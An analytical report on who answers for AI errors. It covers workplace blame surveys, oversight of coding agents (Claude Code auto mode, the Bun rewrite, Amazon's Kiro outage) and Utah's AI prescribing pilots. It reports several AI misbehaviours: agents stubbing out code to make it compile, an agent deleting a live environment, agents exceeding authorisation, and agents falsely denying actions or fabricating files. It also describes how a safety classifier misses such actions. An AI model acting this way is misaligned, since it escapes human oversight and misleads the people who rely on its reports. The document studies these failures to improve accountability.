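Suppose a benefits system asks an official whether a parent's payslips are genuine and whether the requested childcare hours fit her job, and refuses the application if either answer is no. The official correctly accepts the payslips but misreads the job and answers no to the second question. The office can then see from the log why the application was refused and whose mistake caused it. If the system had only asked "High risk: refuse?", the office would know who clicked the button but not why.

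The argument is stronger when the answers interact. An investigator with the original program could change one recorded answer and run the program again to see whether the result changes. This works well for the last answer, but changing an early one may raise questions that nobody answered at the time, so the investigator has to guess how the person would have replied. The same problem would arise with the record of a lawyer who writes a brief over 50 exchanges with a language model. If someone kept the log, though, it would still show when a false quotation first appeared.

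The other half of the trade-off is also doubtful, because a single approval at the end shows who approved the output but not who deserves blame for it. A person who could not assess the output does not meet the epistemic condition, even if they signed it. Cigna's denial letters named a doctor, but that did little to show who was responsible for the denial.

Legal responsibility often does not depend on tracing causes. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, whether they had one exchange with a chatbot or 50. Where no such rule exists, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases on mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Some victims had worked for several employers who exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell which exposure had caused the cancer. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. An employer responsible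 for 30% of the exposure might pay 30% of the damages. A 2006 law then let victims claim full damages from one employer, who could recover shares from the others.

Applied to AI, this would let an injured person sue a deployer that overworked its reviewers or a provider that trained its system on badly biased data, without proving which failing caused the harm. Dividing the compensation between the companies would be difficult. Years of exposure give a rough measure of each employer's share, but there is no similar measure for comparing tired reviewers with biased data. Under the rule in the 2006 law, the victim would at least be paid before the companies settled that dispute.

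### Whom other people blame

Unlike the drone experiment, in which participants judged themselves, workplace surveys ask people to judge others. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, ran the survey in September 2026.

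Respondents considered a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Each was randomly told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it without review. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed the company's leaders, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. In total, 56% blamed the leaders or the safety department, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI draft.

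If the three groups were about equal in size, the 17-point difference between reviewed and unreviewed drafts probably isn't due to chance, but the 7-point difference between unreviewed and human-written drafts easily could be. Respondents seem to have cared more about the missing review than about the use of AI.

These workers did not treat the nearest employee as a moral crumple zone, though they may have sympathised with someone in a job like theirs. The fall from 56% to 39% is less reassuring. Review may have made the leaders and the safety department look more careful, or moved some of the blame to the reviewer. Either way, a company could benefit from a sign-off even if the reviewer didn't have time to find the mistake.

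Some company leaders may also believe that reviews are happening when they are not. In the same survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 23% of safety professionals, who are presumably well placed to know, said the same. Just 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents.

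The business communications company 8x8 surveyed technology leaders about AI agents, and 52% held the chief information officer accountable for the agents' errors, even when someone else had control (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*). An executive can therefore be in a position like that of Elish's operators. But "accountable" may mean only that the officer has to explain the error, and a company can reasonably want one senior person to do that.

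It is often unclear who controls AI. The consultancy Pearl Meyer asked whether it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI, and 34% of top executives said yes, compared with 53% of board members (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*). The question was about authority rather than blame, but people who do not know who decides cannot reliably blame the right person. Managers in a Wharton study also found it unclear who should answer when AI fails (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) compares studies that give different answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

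These surveys had different respondents and covered different failures, so they do not establish a general rule about blame. Nobody asked supervisors and outsiders about the same failure, so the surveys also cannot show whether the two groups agree. Researchers could show observers the tenth drone flight and ask them to rate the participant's responsibility. If observers blamed a participant with one option as much as one with six, supervisors without any real choice would face blame that they do not feel they deserve. The order of reading affected how mock jurors judged radiologists, so the number of options might affect observers' judgments too.

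### Why it matters what supervisors feel

A supervisor who does not feel responsible may check less carefully. The drone experiment could not test this, but an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group comes closer to doing so. Dunham (2026) writes about their July 2026 paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

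About 1,200 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They all reviewed the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had. For most managers, the label made hardly any difference. But among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers reviewing the AI employee's work found about 16% fewer errors than those reviewing the AI tool's work.

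The same managers were also more likely to ask someone else to double-check the work. Wiles thinks they saw the review as "already not my job". That is plausible, but the experiment changed the label and did not directly change the managers' sense of responsibility. The effect also comes from a subgroup of fewer than 300 people, and companies that put software on their charts may differ from others in how they review work.

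Wiles advises companies to give every agent a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. This would make it harder for managers to pass the review along, and it would fill the gap that TRADESAFE found in company policies. But naming an owner in advance would not help someone in the position of a drone participant with one option, who had no way to prevent the crash. The owner also needs the power to change what the agent does or switch it off, and enough time to notice when that is necessary.

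## Engineers who approve the work of coding agents

Many software engineers already take responsibility for an agent's work in the way Wiles recommends. They give a coding agent a task, approve some of its steps and then accept the result under their own name. This work can be harder to check than a draft brief, which a lawyer can read in full before signing, because the agent may write thousands of lines of code and also delete files and change settings.

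### From a task to a merged change

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online checkout. The agent is a language model with access to the engineer's files and a command line, which it can use to run other programs. It reads the relevant code and may propose a plan, then edits some files and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the model, which tries something else. A long task can take hundreds of steps.

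Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally stopped for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a user therefore could not start a large task and walk away. The finished work usually arrives as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code with every added or deleted line marked. The change becomes part of the product once somebody merges it.

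The engineer can refuse a plan, a single command or the finished code, but each check has a drawback. A plan is short enough to read, but the agent may depart from it. The finished code does not show what the agent did while producing it, such as emptying a database or copying a password to another server. Checking commands before they run can stop that kind of harm, but it interrupts the engineer most often.

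### What a 97% approval rate shows

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, users were accepting 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although they rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans.

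As with any low override rate, the 97% figure alone is weak evidence of how much attention people paid, since most commands are probably harmless. It also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but they may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

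Anthropic also measured attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

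| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught just 5% of the 116 that auto mode missed. On these numbers, adding human approval after the automated check would barely improve safety, though it would put a person's name on the record.

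The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with their own data at stake might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also benefits commercially if its product interrupts people less. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the likely reason, but testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline.

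Auto mode's classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared code's history.

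In August 2026 auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans. Users who keep it no longer approve most commands. At most they approve the mode itself, which Anthropic chooses for anyone who does not change the setting. If auto mode lets a destructive command through, the log contains no human approval for that command, and it would be unfair to treat the user as having approved it.

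Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. But even early in a session, the testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands. An approval prompt therefore won't be enough, and a company that follows Anthropic's advice will need reviewers who know the system and have time to think.

### A million lines in 11 days

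Approving finished code is also difficult when there is too much of it to read. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, and wrote the first version himself in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation of 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

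That is about 48,700 lines of the original a day, or roughly 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. The change he merged added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them all once, so nobody could have read every line before the merge.

Several other checks took the place of reading:

- *Tests.* Bun already had about 60,000 tests, written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new program. Sumner merged it only after all of them had passed on every platform.
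- *Comparison with the old program.* The agents translated file by file and kept the same structure, so that a reviewer could put the Zig and Rust versions side by side.
- *Automated review.* At least two further instances of Claude examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong.

Sumner himself mostly supervised this process. He read the agents' guide, watched their outputs, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the code. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point the agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins to get the code to compile. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

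By merging the code, Sumner therefore vouched that the new program had passed the old one's tests and that he had good reason to trust the process that produced it, but not that a person had found each line correct. His position resembles that of Robert Ashall in *Mazur*, who directed the work and so was responsible for claims he might never have read. Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate decisions, and when he merged the code he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it. In July, before the new Bun's formal release, Willison (2026) found file names from the Rust version inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

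The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Sumner writes that most of these errors came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked that an operation had returned the expected result. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust removed it from release builds, along with the operation inside it, so the feature worked in debugging builds and failed in release builds. A reviewer who compares the two versions side by side is likely to miss this kind of error, and using two instances of the same model as reviewers does not help much if both tend to miss it.

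The new version has these 19 regressions but fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so the process seems to have worked well. But it had the unusual advantages of an existing program that showed what the new one should do and a supervisor who had written much of that program himself. Goldberg (2026) reports in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that autonomous agents wrote every line of Amazon's emulator, which partly shared these advantages because it imitates existing cloud services on a developer's own computer. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and if the agent also writes the tests, passing them may only show that the code and the tests reflect the same misunderstanding.

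### Amazon's disputed outages

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro change a system that shows customers their spending. Employees told the Financial Times that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

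Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarises the newspaper's report. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made those permissions broader than expected. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem and had not intervened.

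In February 2026 Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

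The two accounts are compatible. Narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and a more cautious agent would probably have done no harm that day even with the excess permissions. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but the public accounts don't show how likely an engineer with the same permissions would have been to delete a live environment to fix a problem in it.

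In March, several outages hit Amazon's retail website within a week, one lasting six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to the most critical changes.

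Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own description. It also said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which puts some of the responsibility on the organisation.

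The bluntest critic is Corey Quinn, whose business helps companies cut their AWS bills. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), he argues that Amazon lays off staff, pushes those who remain to use AI, and then blames them for supervising it badly. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October. Quinn does not claim that the outages were unusually frequent, and nobody has shown that the layoffs caused them. His criticism is stronger as a point about incentives, because Amazon sells Kiro and also employs the engineers who used it, so blaming "user error" protects its product at its staff's expense. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, though Amazon's statement did not name or blame any individual engineer.

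Accounts also conflict on whether Amazon introduced a rule on senior approval. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon denied this. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which every change needed two reviews and written documentation. The denial and the report of the reset could both be accurate if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not AI had helped write them.

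A senior sign-off rule would be hard to follow wherever agents write most of the code. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of eight colleagues who each submit 1,000 AI-assisted lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, reading each day's code would take 16 hours. The senior engineer would have to delay most of the work or approve much of it unread, and would be responsible for all of it once approved. Limiting the rule to a few critical systems, as the reset did, makes more sense.

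Pay and promotion also affect how carefully engineers check agents' work. In an October 2026 memo, Amazon's engineering leaders told engineers to apply AI in their daily work as soon as possible, but to measure themselves by long-term outcomes. They called measures such as the use of AI tools or the number of code changes "deeply flawed" (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Measuring by outcomes is sensible, because a target for the number of changes puts engineers who take time to read the code at a disadvantage. However, the leaders conceded that outcomes are slow to appear and hard to isolate, and they defended the flawed measures as well correlated with results for now.

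### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers are gradually losing the ability to review, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, giving reviewers more time will not be enough. Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. When an agent usually works, people have little reason to keep these up. When it fails, they have to step in with skills they have seldom used. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

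They add that weak oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues cite uneven evidence. The most relevant study they cite, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, looked at experienced developers who supervise coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that developers take shortcuts, but not that they lose skill. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other activities, such as a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote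 essays with a language model.

The decline in Anthropic's experiment does not show a loss of skill either, because it happened within one session. A tired tester may do better the next morning, but a night's rest may not help an engineer who has not debugged a program for two years. Only studies that follow engineers over months or years, and test them without an agent, could show whether the second problem is as serious as the paper suggests.

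Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions into one batch for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have engineers regularly do some work without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they produce. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work, and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

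Anthropic's results suggest taking people out of the routine checks instead. Even if breaks and training tripled their success rate, the testers would catch about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of what auto mode caught. It seems better to let software check single commands and save human attention for plans, releases and decisions that are hard to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since their list includes automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval.

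But the automated check still relies on a person. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to judge a difficult case without having followed the work that led to it. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and a better classifier makes it worse in one respect, because the user is asked less often and gets less practice.

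Sumner could supervise 64 instances of Claude at once partly because he had spent years writing Bun by hand. The longer-term concern is that engineers who have only ever approved agents' work would be less prepared for the same job. They might still learn to design good tests and spot a failing process, the skills Sumner used most, but nobody yet knows whether people can acquire those skills without writing much code.

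### When the agent's own account is false

An engineer who cannot read all the code or watch every step depends on the agent's report of what it did. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures from users, for example by fabricating a file or substituting another source for one they could not open.

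False reports undermine accountability because the person who approves the work may repeat them in good faith. Suppose an agent cannot run the tests for the checkout fix but reports that they all passed. The engineer merges the code and tells a manager that it was tested, and customers lose their orders. The engineer contributed to the outcome but did not know the most important fact, that the tests had never run, and so may not meet the epistemic condition of moral responsibility. Asking the agent what happened may only produce another false account, and the agent does not risk losing a job by lying, as an employee would.

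The remedy is to check the agent's work against evidence it did not write. Before merging the new Bun, Sumner confirmed for himself that the tests were running and the agents had not skipped any. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest occasionally giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports that it cannot do it.

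Anthropic built a similar precaution into auto mode. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell where the agent got a particular detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel. In Anthropic's tests, though, including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions.

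If a coding agent falsely reports in its summary that it ran the tests, whether the engineer who approved the work deserves blame depends largely on what records the employer kept. An engineer who had time to check a reliable log showing that the tests never ran was careless to rely on the summary. If the employer provided only the summary, or a log that the agent could edit, the engineer had no good way to discover the truth, and the employer should answer for the failure.

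## Utah's prescribing pilots

Anthropic ended most command approvals in Claude Code by changing a default setting. Utah is testing a similar reduction in human approvals in medicine, but in stages set out in contracts. Doctors first approve every prescription an AI system writes, then review its decisions afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency created in 2024, runs a "sandbox" for products that existing state rules would block. Each company signs an agreement with the office and the agency that regulates its field. The agreement relaxes particular rules during the test. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a first test can last 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Two of the companies are Doctronic, whose system renews about 190 common medications, and Nolla Health, whose system has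 issued new acne prescriptions since October 2026.

### From approval to sampling

The rules for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". A patient seeking a renewal proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can order 30, 60 or 90 days' supply from a pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor takes over. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

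Nolla's system has to diagnose the patient as well. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is limited to milder acne in adults and to low-risk topical treatments such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Automatic "hard stops" block or escalate any case in which the patient is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review.

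| What a physician does | Nolla | Doctronic, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Approves prescriptions before they go out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Checks a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state describes Nolla's stages differently. It requires two physicians to approve each early prescription, and later a monthly sample of at least 10%. The company must also apply to leave the first stage, after showing at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A company can hardly collect hundreds of cases from 100 patients, so either the first stage will last longer than Bruce reports or the state will accept less evidence than it describes.

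The state has already tightened Doctronic's first stage. The company must now reach 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications before it can ask to move that group forward. This is an improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug. If the groups match the nine or more classes in the original drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

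In both pilots, cases that the software does not approve go to a doctor. California's rule for insurers similarly allows only a clinician to issue a refusal, but wrongly approving a medicine can do as much harm as wrongly refusing one.

### Whose prescription it is

In every pilot, a licensed doctor is the prescriber of record, even for prescriptions no doctor has seen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a doctor approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system. This resembles Robert Ashall's responsibility for unread claims in *Mazur*.

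However, Ashall answered to his regulator, while Doctronic's named doctors are partly exempt from theirs. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber". It also agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxed several telehealth duties, including the duty to give patients their medical records. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with these terms.

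The exemption covers only a doctor who does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider, so a named doctor who phones a patient about a doubtful renewal may lose it. It probably doesn't cover doctors who approve renewals in the first stage either, because they do more than lend their names. The exemption will matter most once the system starts sending orders by itself.

Utah can relax only its own rules. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) discusses what role the FDA should have. The federal exclusion for decision-support software requires that a health professional be able to review the basis of each recommendation. A system that sends orders without a doctor's review would have trouble meeting that requirement.

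Patients can still sue. Each company must either pay claims from its own funds or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. Doctronic has a policy that explicitly covers its system, according to Medical Economics (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring its activities under the pilot. Nolla's terms of service cannot limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause.

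This places far more responsibility on the company than courts have placed on the makers of AI tools for invented citations. But a contract with the state does not determine how a court will rule. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company will have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked the courts to decide. If a court held that only professionals owe a professional duty of care, or if a self-insured company ran out of money, an injured patient might have to seek compensation from the doctor named on the prescription, who would then be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

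Doctronic must report to the state each month on how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but a patient who is hospitalized after a bad renewal may never think to tell Doctronic. For pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can end any pilot at any time without giving a reason.

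### Five months of renewals

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors considered 31% of the system's escalations overly cautious.

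At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The first doctor would question about 65 of the recommended renewals, and both doctors would question about 22. Once the system sends orders by itself, those 22 would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. Some might be harmless, since the doctors had only asked for more information.

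The 91% is a better estimate than the 97% of how often a single doctor agrees, and it would fall short of the 95% the state expects from Nolla. The second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. A fair comparison would also give second doctors some of the renewals the first had approved. Supporters prefer the higher figure. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cites the 97% and calls the review "very reasonable".

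The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the system missed it, both doctors might approve the renewal. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for those records among the state's changes to the pilot.

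About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities that someone might exploit to trick the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor had to authorise every prescription during this period, so the results do not show what happens without a doctor's authorisation.

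### What 100 or 500 cases can reveal

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 500 cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that rate is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

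| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Serious errors in 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record can't show that. A 0.6% rate may be tolerable for acne creams, depending on what counts as a serious error, but it would be much harder to accept for some of Doctronic's drugs. The original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the state has since removed. Ruling out a serious-error rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

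The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, like the better reviewer in the invented 1,000-case example, then finding no serious errors in 500 cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 1%. Reviewers who see the system's recommendation before forming their own view may catch fewer errors.

The evidence on hard stops is weaker still, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether it works. If 5% of patients should be turned away, a sample of 500 includes just 25 of them. A system could catch all 25 and still have a true miss rate as high as 11%. Nolla could test the hard stops more cheaply by running hundreds of invented patients through the system, some of whom mention a pregnancy only in passing.

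Changes to the system can make the earlier cases less informative. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many escalations too cautious. That would spare patients some needless appointments, but it would probably also let through some bad renewals that the old version would have escalated. After such a change, the state should require doctors to review new cases before it relaxes the review requirement.

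Sampling can find errors after prescriptions are issued, but slowly. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5% contain a serious error. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of that month's five errors. Over a year, the samples would almost certainly include some, but by the end of that year about 60 patients would have received a prescription with a serious error.

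### Access and the doctors' objections

The argument for the pilots starts with the shortage of doctors. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulties such as getting a prescription. Even if he is right, nobody knows how many of those people AI renewals would help. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment faces a real risk, and the office has heard from users who valued 24-hour service and help in several languages.

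The proposal also notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A system that asks about side effects and new medicines at every renewal may check more than a busy practice does. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, is not very worried about the pilot, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician. The board also complained that it learned of the pilot only after the pilot was running. In June the American College of Physicians (2026),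 which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice".

A day later, the state replied to the board that physicians would review every AI recommendation during the first phase, according to TechTarget. That does not answer the objection to the later phases, when patients will get their medicine before a doctor reviews the decision. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore said the partnership ensures that automation supports human judgement rather than replacing it. His description also fits the first phase better than the later ones. Since the dispute, the office and the board have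 formed a working group that discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

A trial could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign willing patients to renew prescriptions through the AI or in the usual way, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits over a year. Doctronic's benchmarks cover approvals, agreement with doctors, escalations, technical success, customer satisfaction and speed. The state plans to measure health outcomes later, and its slides for the board list clinical trials among the long-term models it is considering.

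The same slides include a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If 40 companies each tested a system with a true serious-error rate of 0.6% on 500 cases, about two of the systems would, by chance, make no serious errors.
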